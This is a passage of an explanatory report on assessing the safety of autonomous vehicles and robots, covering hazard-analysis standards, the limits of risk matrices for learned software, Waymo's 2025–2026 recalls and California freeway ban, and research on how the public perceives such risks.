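The matrix helps analysts rank hazards they have already found. Other methods help them find hazards or specify how much work each hazard demands. The International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262) covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics malfunction, for example when a motor controller sticks at full power. The standard explicitly leaves out how well the electronics perform when nothing is broken.

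Analysts using ISO 26262 rate severity from S1 to S3, exposure from E1 to E4 and controllability from C1 to C3, with a zero on each scale for negligible cases. Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability is the chance that the driver or others at risk can avoid the harm, and C3 means that fewer than 90% of them usually could. The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) reproduces a table in which the level depends only on the sum of the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management (QM). Higher levels call for more demanding development and testing, but the level does not predict an accident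 rate.

A camera in perfect working order can still fail to recognise a person carrying a large mirror. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448) addresses harm that arises in this way, without any fault. It covers incomplete specifications, sensors or software that are not good enough for the task, foreseeable misuse, and mistakes by remote helpers, but not deliberate abuse. Stepping in front of a delivery robot to see whether it will stop is probably close to the boundary between misuse and abuse.

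ISO wrote both standards for production road vehicles, though the distinction between a fault and a shortcoming applies equally to pavement robots. Both are being revised. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current, and a 12-week ballot on a draft revision of Part 8 opened on 14 October 2026. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would be published in 2027. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is also current, and its revision was still a working draft in July 2026.

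System-theoretic process analysis looks for harm that can arise from interactions between parts of a system, even when each part works as intended. Analysts draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part and what feedback it returns. For every command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or late, or stop it too soon. They then work out how each case could arise. For instance, a remote supervisor sees a clear pavement and tells a robot to proceed, but the video is two seconds old and a child has since stepped out. The supervisor followed the procedure, the robot obeyed and the radio link met its specification. An MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), proposes combining this analysis with the military matrix, using the effectiveness of the mitigations in place of probability. Analysts then do not have to invent a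 frequency, but the result no longer estimates how often harm will occur.

A safety case combines these analyses into one argument about the safety of a particular use in a specified environment. UL 4600, a standard for products that operate without human supervision, lists topics that a developer's argument must address, but it sets no test that a vehicle must pass. "We're not standardizing the product," Philip Koopman says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the third edition, which appears to be the latest.

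A safety case gives a reviewer specific claims to challenge, but a badly supported argument can still look complete. In one example from UL Standards & Engagement, a developer supports the claim that a vehicle avoids pedestrians by arguing that it steers around those it detects, or stops if it cannot steer around them. A critical reader would ask for evidence about the pedestrians that the vehicle fails to detect.

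*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough for highly automated vehicles that rely on machine learning. It recommends adding UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083.

### Why likelihood ratings break down for learned software

Learned software gets its behaviour from training examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. In the delivery robot example, the software missed one pedestrian in 10,000. A real development team could measure such a rate on a test set, but it would hold only for situations resembling those in the test. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues observe in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) that autonomous systems must behave appropriately in a wide range of circumstances that nobody has clearly delimited. If no one thought of a pedestrian in a carnival costume or a toddler crawling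 after a ball, those cases will be missing from the hazard list and will have no rating in the matrix.

Engineers cannot measure the probability of a rare event by direct testing, even when the event is on the list. By the rule of three, they would need 3 million robot lifetimes without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a death is below one in a million per lifetime. They therefore estimate the probability of each step separately and multiply the results, as in the example, which assumes that the steps fail independently. Suppose instead that the robot fails to detect people mainly on dark, wet evenings, when half of pedestrians fail to step aside because their umbrellas block their view of the robot. The true collision rate is then five times the estimate, even though every average used in the estimate was correct.

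A risk estimate can also become out of date when a robot's design changes. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers qualify an unchanged spacecraft design only once, however many units they build. An update to learned software changes the design of every robot in the fleet at once. Retraining a robot to recognise wheelchairs could alter how it responds to prams, and repeating the old tests would reveal this only if they included prams.

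The Department of Defense's 2012 standard, which predates modern machine learning, states that the failure probability of a software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot come from historical data. Analysts therefore assess software by its degree of control instead of its probability of failure. Software is classed as Autonomous, the top category, if it can cause harm before anyone or anything could intervene, and as Semi-Autonomous if an independent mechanism has time to intervene.

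Control and severity together determine how thoroughly the programme must examine the software. For a delivery robot that could kill someone, both categories lead to the most demanding set of tasks: analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. If the programme skips or only partly completes these tasks, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. This sensibly avoids a made-up probability, but it measures the care taken over the software rather than the chance of harm. Reading the code also shows less about a learned system, because its behaviour depends largely on millions of numbers set during training.

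### Assuring a team

With a remote supervisor, the chance of harm also depends on factors outside the robot, such as the supervisor's workload. If one person supervises 20 robots, and each robot asks for help three times an hour for 30 seconds at a time, the supervisor is busy for half of every hour and roughly half the requests have to wait. With 40 robots, the supervisor would be busy all the time and the queue would keep growing. The robots are identical in both cases, so a probability rating for the robot alone would not reflect the difference.

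The supervisor is part of the system that engineers must assess, but has no specification or fixed failure rate. Hobbs and colleagues point out that older technology readiness scales assume human controllers, who bring values and an understanding of context. A machine does not automatically gain those qualities when people delegate authority to it. ISO 26262's controllability rating also loses its usual meaning in driverless vehicles. Khastgir and colleagues note that there is no driver to fall back on, so the pedestrian may have to avoid the harm.

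*Beyond Human Error*, a project summary from CRUSER, a robotics consortium at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes the safety assessment of autonomous systems as an open problem in basic research. Engineers may want a condition to hold at all times, such as "no robot moves unless its path is clear". CRUSER finds no method for turning such a condition into precise, verifiable requirements, particularly when people and machines share the work. It also argues that commanders who remain responsible for a team will avoid even capable machines unless the lines of responsibility are clear, and that MIL-STD-882E does not meet this need. The summary argues for research funding, but the 62 gaps found by the Pentagon's own working group suggest that people outside academia are also dissatisfied with the standard.

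In *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*, Gillespie (2022) proposes a method for teams that reassign tasks as they work. It starts from the requirement that an inquiry can trace every decision and action to an identifiable person or role. Gillespie arranges the team in levels, adapting a design for uncrewed military vehicles. A human Team Leader is at the top. Below the leader are the interface, a task manager that allocates the work, the units that manage individual tasks, and the people and equipment that carry them out. Each unit, whether human or machine, reports to only one unit above it.

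Before acting, a unit predicts the consequences of its options, ranks them and checks its first choice against its "authorised power", the range of actions it may take without referring to a higher level. If that choice is outside the range, it tries another. If no option is within its authority, it enters a fail-safe mode and informs the unit above, which solves the problem or passes it up, ultimately to the Team Leader. A delivery robot might be authorised to stop or steer around a pedestrian, but not to leave the pavement for the road. In Gillespie's own example, a home-care robot may offer an approved medicine again five minutes after the person refuses it. Several refusals trigger an alert, because the situation now needs medical judgement.

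The task manager can move work between machines quickly, but people need enough time and information to make a considered decision. The interface therefore monitors the Team Leader's workload and suggests ways to reduce it, leaving the choice to the leader. Gillespie allows machine learning to interpret sensor data, predict outcomes and rank options, but the function that authorises action must not contain software that could go on learning. A learned component might still choose badly, but only among actions that someone has approved in advance.

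Gillespie's method makes the assessors' task easier, because they check whether a limit holds instead of predicting everything that learned software might do, but the limits are hard to set. Gillespie acknowledges that "reasonable" behaviour is a social and legal idea that engineers cannot define alone, and that human decision times will be hard to model. If units refer too many false alarms to their leader, the leader will stop trusting them. The paper works through scenarios but reports no trial of such a team. A fail-safe mode can also create a hazard. For example, a robot that stops whenever it is unsure may block a wheelchair user's path.

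### How far analysts agree

Khastgir and colleagues tested how consistently experts rate the same hazard. They gave three groups of four people with experience in car safety a description of a driverless pod with no steering wheel and a top speed of 25 km/h. The groups first assigned integrity levels ranging from A to C to the hazard of the pod hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The researchers then shuffled the groups and asked again. Two groups chose C, and the third chose QM, which is three levels lower and would have exempted the developer from the standard's requirements.

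The researchers next supplied rules for deriving severity and controllability from speeds, distances and braking. In the following round, the three groups gave three different levels for each of the two events. In the last round, they agreed on level A for unintended braking but still differed by up to two levels on hitting a pedestrian. The researchers wrote no rules for exposure because they expected every group to choose E4, but exposure ratings for the pedestrian event varied more than those for severity or controllability.

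The participants attributed the disagreements to differences in experience, training and assumptions about the pod. The experiment shows that people following the same standard can reach different answers, but not how often professional teams would disagree. It had only twelve participants, with limited information and 25 minutes per round, and professional teams know their product far better. Khastgir and colleagues also note that manufacturers have a commercial reason to prefer lower levels, because higher ones cost more to meet.

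Some of the disagreement may come from the scales. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that ISO 26262 lets analysts judge exposure either by how often a situation occurs or by the share of operating time it takes up. A robot that makes 10 five-second pavement crossings a day does so on almost every trip, which suggests an exposure rating of E4. But those crossings take up only 50 seconds of an eight-hour day, or 0.17%, which suggests E2. With the highest severity and the lowest controllability, the rating based on frequency gives level D and the one based on time gives level B.

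Language models have a similar weakness. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for models that carry out this kind of analysis, found that they often left out details such as bends and slippery surfaces and misjudged controllability, meaning whether a driver could avoid the harm. One wrong controllability rating can change the integrity level.

Engineers reply that structured judgement can at least be audited. MIL-STD-882E requires a programme to document its numerical definitions of probability, its risk assessments and who accepted each risk, so a reviewer can find the assumption that produced a rating. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) gives this reply some support from computer security. Two assessors used a fixed scoring guide to rate the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60% and came within one point on 96.7%. Random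 scores would come within one point 62.5% of the time, which makes the second figure less impressive, but agreement was still well above chance. The assessors tended to disagree where documents described a safeguard without proof that anyone had enforced it, and they settled unclear cases by giving the lower score. Because they were rating written records, these assessors' task was probably easier than predicting what a robot will do on a busy pavement.

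Analysts can also agree on a rating that is wrong. Under Khastgir and colleagues' rules, a pod that hits a stationary pedestrian at less than 11 km/h is rated S0, meaning no injuries. If analysts applied that rule to a delivery robot that bumps into a frail person waiting at a bus stop, they would all rate the collision S0, and the assessment would omit the risk of a fatal fall.

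## Failures and harms that crash rates miss

An operating record, like an assessment, can omit a hazard. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo had reported no collisions or injuries in the construction-zone incidents that led to the order. Less than four months earlier, IIHS had reported that Waymo's cars have 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers.

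Both the DMV and IIHS could be right. IIHS left motorways out of its comparison, and a crash rate includes a dangerous mistake only if it ends in a crash.

### How the freeway ban came about

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form on which a manufacturer describes a defect, Waymo reports that one car in Phoenix on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

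Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. A software recall needs no garage visit, and Waymo owns every affected car, so the company installed the new version itself. It began the installation on 16 June, started to resume freeway trips on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June.

Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company's next filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three came days after another software update, on 6 November, intended to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. A day later, Rivers also reports, a Waymo on another Bay Area freeway tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with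 a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

The DMV's restriction took effect the following day. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that it covers Waymo's permits for both carrying passengers and driverless testing. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson said that the new incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions, and that the order would stand until Waymo demonstrated an effective fix. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, and on 19 November it filed two recalls.

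News reports disagree on some details. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the three-car incident to 5 November. The recall documents' date of 9 November is more likely, because KQED reported on 17 November that the incident happened the previous week. One report said the November recalls covered 3,871 vehicles, but that is the June figure. Rivers gives 4,488, which is apparently the whole driverless fleet.

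The other November recall concerns hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo was following an officer's directions at a junction when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

| Problem | Recall | Vehicles | Events listed | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
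| Driving past stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | Fix installed; NHTSA is reviewing whether it worked |
| Entering freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries | Fix installed; similar entries from October |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 entries, no collisions | No final fix; cars kept off freeways |
| Misjudging police hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision | Fix installed by 6 November |

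### Near misses and rare situations

The case for acting before anyone is hurt rests on how such an injury would happen. For closed lanes:

expected injuries = closures encountered × chance of entering × chance that an entry injures someone

An injury record shows only the result of this multiplication. If a fleet has encountered few closures, the result can be zero even when the cars handle them badly. Engineers can use near misses to estimate the middle term long before there are injuries to count.

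They provide much less information about the last term. If 24% of such entries led to a collision, a run of 11 without one would still happen about 5% of the time. The 11 entries without a collision are therefore compatible with a collision in almost one entry in four, and also with one in 10,000. The evidence may be even weaker than that, because cars that enter the same closure on the same day are not independent tests.

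How much a near miss should worry a regulator depends on what other protection remained. In the school-bus recall, Waymo argued that its cars' sensors could still detect and avoid people even as the cars wrongly drove past a bus. This is reasonable, because a car can misjudge a bus and still detect a child. The same argument is harder to make about the construction zones. Some cars had failed to recognise that they were in one, and the June update made them slow down when they detected that they might be. A worker there may step out from behind a lorry, relying on the cones to keep traffic away.

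A good average crash rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose, using invented figures, that a robotaxi fleet has 67 injury crashes in 100 million miles, where human drivers would have had 377. In those miles, the fleet also encounters 1,000 closed lanes and enters 50 of them, injuring a worker once. Human drivers would have entered only one of the 1,000.

- Robotaxis: 1,000 × 5% × 2% = 1 injured worker
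- Human drivers: 1,000 × 0.1% × 2% = 0.02 injured workers

The robotaxis are 50 times as dangerous to road workers as human drivers. But the injured worker raises the fleet's total only from 67 to 68 injury crashes, still 82% below the human figure. A fleet that averages about 67 crashes over the long run could have anywhere from about 52 to 85 by chance, so nobody would notice one more. The fleet still prevents about 300 injury crashes, and a regulator who looked only at the total would have no reason to protect the workers.

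Miles are a poor measure of exposure to freeway closures. Most freeway miles involve keeping to a lane at a steady speed, so a fleet can drive many of them without meeting a closure. When Waymo opened freeway trips to the public, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master", as eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* reported. By then the company had driven millions of freeway miles in testing, but a count of closures handled correctly would have been better evidence about this hazard.

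### One fault in thousands of cars

When a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus, every car with the same software may repeat the mistake in the same situation, whereas a human driver's mistake reveals little about how anyone else drives. Waymo describes such a fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, when a car had correctly stopped for a school bus, the software could wrongly classify the car as obstructing the bus. The older feature would then make the car drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The feature had not caused this problem before the update, so miles driven on earlier versions could not have revealed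 it. This supports Koopman's suggestion that companies restart their mileage count after major changes.

Waymo's monitoring caught the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a stopped school bus and then drove past it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall on 10 December. It reported that all 3,067 vehicles had the defect.

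A fault shared by many cars affects the worst day more than the average. If 1,000 cars all meet an unusual situation on the same evening, and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the average is one failure and the chance of ten or more is about one in 10 million. If the cars instead share a fault that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being triggered in all of them at once, the average is still one failure, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that all 1,000 fail. Real fleets fall between these extremes because cars in different places receive different sensor readings. Still, Waymo's 13 construction-zone entries in the spring happened on only three days, which suggests common causes.

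Shared software also lets a company correct every car within days, which nobody can do for human drivers. But if the correction is incomplete, every car keeps the remaining fault. By November 2025, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would comply. Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* that Waymo said its updates had already meaningfully improved performance.

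A year later, on 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. In one of the Austin violations, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

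Violations continued after the fix, but the fix may still have made them less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period since the fix includes roughly nine months of school. Even if the monthly number of violations had fallen by three-quarters, there would have been slightly more after the fix than before it (9 × 0.25 = 2.25 months' worth, against 2). To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered in each period.

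### Harm without a crash

Crash rates miss some harms however many miles a fleet drives, including those caused by obstructing emergency services. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in its crews' way. If a blocked fire engine arrives two minutes late and someone in the burning building is hurt as a result, nobody enters that injury in the car's record. The robotaxi that tried to pass the rolling roadblock in November 2026 caused a related problem for police, who hold traffic back while they deal with something on the road ahead.

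A fleet can also stop all at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymos stopped at dead traffic lights and added to the congestion. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a confirmation request to remote staff. The outage produced so many requests that a backlog formed. The same cars and staff would have coped on an ordinary day, so a yearly average would not reveal the weakness.

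A ride can frighten passengers without injuring them. Wilkins recounts that in May 2026 a Waymo carrying a couple in San Francisco sped through a freeway construction zone with police in pursuit. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars that entered closed lanes that month, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car had started "freaking out" as the lanes merged. Robotaxi passengers can't shout at a driver to stop, as they could in a taxi. They can ask the car to pull over, but stopping among cones and heavy machinery may also be unsafe.

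The cameras a robotaxi uses to avoid pedestrians also record them. In April 2025 the Los Angeles police published footage from a Waymo while looking for a hit-and-run driver. Most people would probably welcome that use, but passers-by had not agreed to be filmed, and a larger fleet records more of their movements.

Attackers can exploit security flaws to cause the shared-fault problem deliberately. In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre described a weakness in the Bluetooth set-up of several humanoid and four-legged robots made by Unitree, a Chinese company. The robots used the same built-in encryption keys, so an attacker within radio range could take control of one, which could then infect others nearby. The demonstration hurt nobody. A good safety record gives little assurance against such an attack, because past accident rates reflect how a machine behaved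 when nobody was trying to misuse it.

Fear is the hardest of these harms to measure. *AV-PsySafe*, by Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, defines psychological safety in autonomous vehicles as the absence of unacceptable psychological risk from using or misusing the machine's autonomy, where risk combines the probability and severity of psychological harm. The paper points out that the main vehicle safety standards, including ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, cover only physical harm. A movement can be physically safe but so unusual or poorly signalled that people take it for a threat. A delivery robot that always stops 20 centimetres short of pedestrians would never hit one, but a person with poor balance might still dread meeting it.

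In Pittsburgh in 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a road when a delivery robot stopped on the kerb ramp she needed to reach the pavement. The robot never touched her, but it left her in the road as the traffic lights changed. She got out unhurt, and the university suspended the robots. Her fear was justified, because traffic was about to move towards her. In other cases, a machine that poses no danger frightens a bystander. The bystander's belief is mistaken, but the distress is real and should be counted as a harm. Better information or a robot that stopped further away might remove both the mistaken belief and the distress.

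To analyse such harm, Sirgabsou and colleagues adapt system-theoretic process analysis and propose a scale of psychological integrity levels, modelled on those for physical safety. They apply the method to one invented example, in which a car swerves from side to side while changing lanes, refuses the occupant's request to take over and displays a message too vague to understand. The example illustrates the method but does not test it, and it involves only a person inside the car. Bystanders would be harder to study because they have no account with the company and see no message. The definition also does not specify how much fear is "unacceptable", so a regulator would have to decide. The regulator could compare that fear with the distress that the human-operated equivalent causes, since ordinary drivers frighten pedestrians too.

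### Isolated incidents or early warnings

Some safety officials think the public and the authorities give such incidents too much weight. The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road-safety offices, responded to the IIHS study in July 2026 with a statement titled *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often*. GHSA's chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, complained that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while accepting human driving that kills more than 36,000 Americans a year. He wanted officials to judge the technology by consistent data over millions of miles instead of overreacting to "a single viral video" or an isolated incident.

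This is partly right. A media report prompted the first school-bus investigation, and video of the attempt to pass the rolling roadblock circulated widely before the DMV announced its ban. Human drivers also pass school buses and stray into roadworks, and these mistakes rarely make the news. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it told Bloomberg Government that its cars had one-twelfth as many injury crashes with pedestrians as human drivers (*Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). A ban can also cause harm if people who would have taken a robotaxi on the freeway travel with a more dangerous driver instead.

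However, Adkins was speaking before the November incidents, and "isolated" does not describe them well. Waymo's cars entered construction zones or closed lanes at least 24 times between April and November, and the later cases followed a recall meant to prevent them. Adkins himself wanted officials to be able to identify emerging safety issues, as NHTSA and the DMV were trying to do. Millions of miles on city streets also could not have settled a question about freeway closures.

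Whether the ban made people safer overall depends on figures that the crash comparisons do not provide. Suppose that human drivers have 1 injury crash per million freeway miles, that robotaxis have 0.4 excluding those caused by entering closed lanes, and that one closed-lane entry in ten injures someone. If robotaxis enter a closed lane once in 10 million miles, this adds 0.01 injury crashes per million miles, and banning them makes travel more dangerous. If they do so once in 100,000 miles, it adds 1, for a total of 1.4, and the ban makes travel safer. Waymo's June filing lists the entries but not the freeway mileage, so it does not show which case is closer to the truth.

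The most useful evidence would be the failure rate per encounter for autonomous cars and human drivers in the same places. Many American school buses carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing the stop arm, so districts could compare the two rates if Waymo disclosed how often its cars encountered a stopped bus. Cameras at roadworks could allow the same comparison for closed lanes. Waymo's logs could show how fast each car was going, how near it came to a worker and whether it had detected anyone. If Waymo's cars fail no more often than human drivers, and keep well clear of people when they do fail, Adkins's complaint would be largely justified. A higher failure rate that persisted after each update would support the regulators, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

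It would also show how much testing a fix needs. If cars had wrongly passed one in every 1,000 stopped buses before an update, then by the rule of three, the updated cars would have to meet 3,000 stopped buses without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all. Showing a tenfold reduction would take 30,000 buses without a violation. Regulators would still have to decide how to weigh harm to road workers and schoolchildren, who did not choose to take part, against a larger number of injuries prevented elsewhere.

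## Perceived risk and how it is measured

A company can use its logs to count how often its cars enter closed lanes, but to find out how dangerous people think the cars are, researchers have to ask people or infer it from their behaviour. Psychologists began to study these judgements systematically in the 1970s, when much of the public feared nuclear power and most experts considered it safe.

### The psychometric approach

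Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to rate the overall risk of 30 activities and technologies, from skiing to nuclear power. The lay participants were 40 members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation), 30 students and 25 members of a business and professional club. Fifteen professional risk assessors rated the same list. These are some of the resulting ranks, with 1 as the riskiest:

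| Hazard | League members | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 29 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

The experts' ratings closely followed the number of Americans each hazard killed in a year. The correlation was about 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for the lay groups. The experts apparently took "risk" to mean expected annual deaths, which, unlike a rate per unit of exposure, depend on how many people take part. An hour of mountain climbing is far more dangerous than an hour of driving, but few people climb, so the experts ranked climbing near the bottom.

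Lay people ranked nuclear power first for risk, although League members and students gave it the lowest figure on the list when the researchers asked for the number of deaths in an average year. They also thought that a disastrous year could kill a great many people. They disagreed with the experts partly about the facts of how bad an accident could be, and partly about how much a possible catastrophe should count compared with a steady number of deaths each year.

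To find out what else people were judging, the researchers asked them to rate each hazard on qualities such as how new it is, whether people choose to face it and whether they can control it. Many of these ratings are correlated. For example, hazards that seem uncontrollable also tend to seem catastrophic. Factor analysis uses these correlations to replace a long list of qualities with a few underlying dimensions, called factors. Each hazard gets a score on each factor, calculated from its ratings on the related qualities.

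A later analysis of 81 hazards and 18 qualities found two main factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread combines lack of control, potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk", combines being new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to cause harm. Nuclear power scored high on both. Dread better predicted how risky lay people considered a hazard and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings were only weakly related to either factor.

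The results depend on which qualities the researchers chose, and a different list could have produced different factors. The researchers also averaged the ratings across participants before the analysis, so the factors describe how hazards differ but reveal little about how people differ. The sample of experts was small, at fifteen people.

### Where autonomous machines fall

The original hazards did not include autonomous vehicles, so the position of these vehicles on the two factors has to come from later work. Hulse, Xie and Galea surveyed nearly 1,000 people for a 2018 study in *Safety Science*. Participants rated autonomous cars as a somewhat low risk overall. They considered autonomous cars riskier than human-driven cars for a passenger but less risky for a pedestrian, and riskier than driverless trains. In a May 2026 YouGov poll, however, similar shares of American adults said they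 would feel unsafe in either role, 61% as a passenger in a driverless car and 62% as a pedestrian in a city that has them.

Few people have ridden in a driverless car, and attitudes to trains suggest that this unfamiliarity matters. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* reported that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board, whereas YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reported that most feel uncomfortable about the cars. London has had automated trains since the 1960s. However, years of use don't guarantee comfort. The law firm Kennedys pointed to the same history in an older survey, in which only 31% of UK respondents were comfortable with autonomous trains. Londoners may also be responding to a real difference in hazard, because trains run on tracks that pedestrians rarely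 cross.

Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that drivers' comfort with fully automated subways and trains rose over those years, while their comfort with robotaxis and privately owned automated cars fell. Malfunction was the most common concern at every level of automation.

That concern is close to the loss of control that forms part of dread. In TBD National Center's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, a survey of 8,567 US adults from February and March 2026, three in four wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong. Robotaxis therefore probably score fairly high on lack of control as well as on novelty. They should score far below nuclear power on potential for catastrophe, because one crash can kill only a few people, although a fault shared by thousands of cars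 would raise the score. These estimates are rough because they are inferred from surveys that did not use Slovic's scales.

The weight of driverless lorries probably adds to people's dread of them. When JD Power (2026) surveyed 2,898 US vehicle owners in April, only 16% were comfortable sharing the road with self-driving semi-trucks, and 43% believed these trucks were less safe than those with human drivers.

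The best evidence on drones is older. Clothier and colleagues surveyed the Australian public for a 2015 study in *Risk Analysis* and found broadly neutral attitudes. Respondents considered drones about as risky as crewed aircraft, and their most common concern was that they knew too little about drones. They also worried about privacy, military use and misuse. On the psychometric map, civilian drones at that time would have been high on unfamiliarity but not especially high on dread.

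Attitudes to robots depend on the task. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. About half were uncomfortable with a robot performing a medical operation on them, and 57% were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car. Attitudes to humanoids and delivery robots are less clear. Xpeng, a carmaker that is also developing humanoids, surveyed people in six European countries in May 2026. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that 21% felt comfortable with "physical AI" in general, but the term covers so many machines that respondents may have had very different ones in mind.

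### Feelings as a shortcut

Risk and benefit tend to go together in the world, because people put up with dangerous things mainly when they are useful. But people tend to judge riskier things to be less beneficial. Slovic and his colleagues explained this with the affect heuristic, a shortcut in which people consult their general feeling about something instead of assessing its risks and benefits separately. Someone who dislikes a technology will then judge it both dangerous and useless.

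Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson tested the idea in a 2000 study. They gave participants information about only the risks or only the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Participants who learned that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, although they had read nothing about the risk. In another experiment, the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit became stronger when participants had to answer quickly, as one would expect if feeling replaces analysis under time pressure.

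Recent polls on driverless cars fit this pattern. In Opinium's *Public attitudes to driverless cars* (2026), a UK poll from April, the most common response was that the cars offer no benefits. In YouGov's US poll, 41% of women were very worried about driverless cars, compared with 24% of men, and 45% of women were not at all enthusiastic about them, compared with 27% of men.

These figures do not show that feeling causes the judgement of risk. Fewer crashes are one of the main benefits offered by driverless cars, so anyone who expects frequent crashes has good reason to think the cars less useful. There is also evidence that people judge the cars' dangers separately, rather than letting a general dislike lower all their safety ratings. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, conducted between 20 February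 and 10 May. Only 9% considered autonomous vehicles safe from crashes, the lowest share for any form of transport in the survey. Yet 23% considered them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber or Lyft rides with a driver. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%.

### How bad a failure would be

People also seem to think more about what would happen if a machine failed than about how often it fails. In *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, Inie (2024) asked more than 450 people from over 30 countries which system they would trust more in each of eight pairs of invented systems, and why. One pair was a driverless goods truck and a driverless overnight bus, and another was drones monitoring the sea and drones monitoring the land. Inie sorted roughly 3,000 written explanations by type of reasoning. When participants mentioned risk, they mostly wrote about the consequences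 of a failure. One preferred the truck because it carried no passengers who could be hurt.

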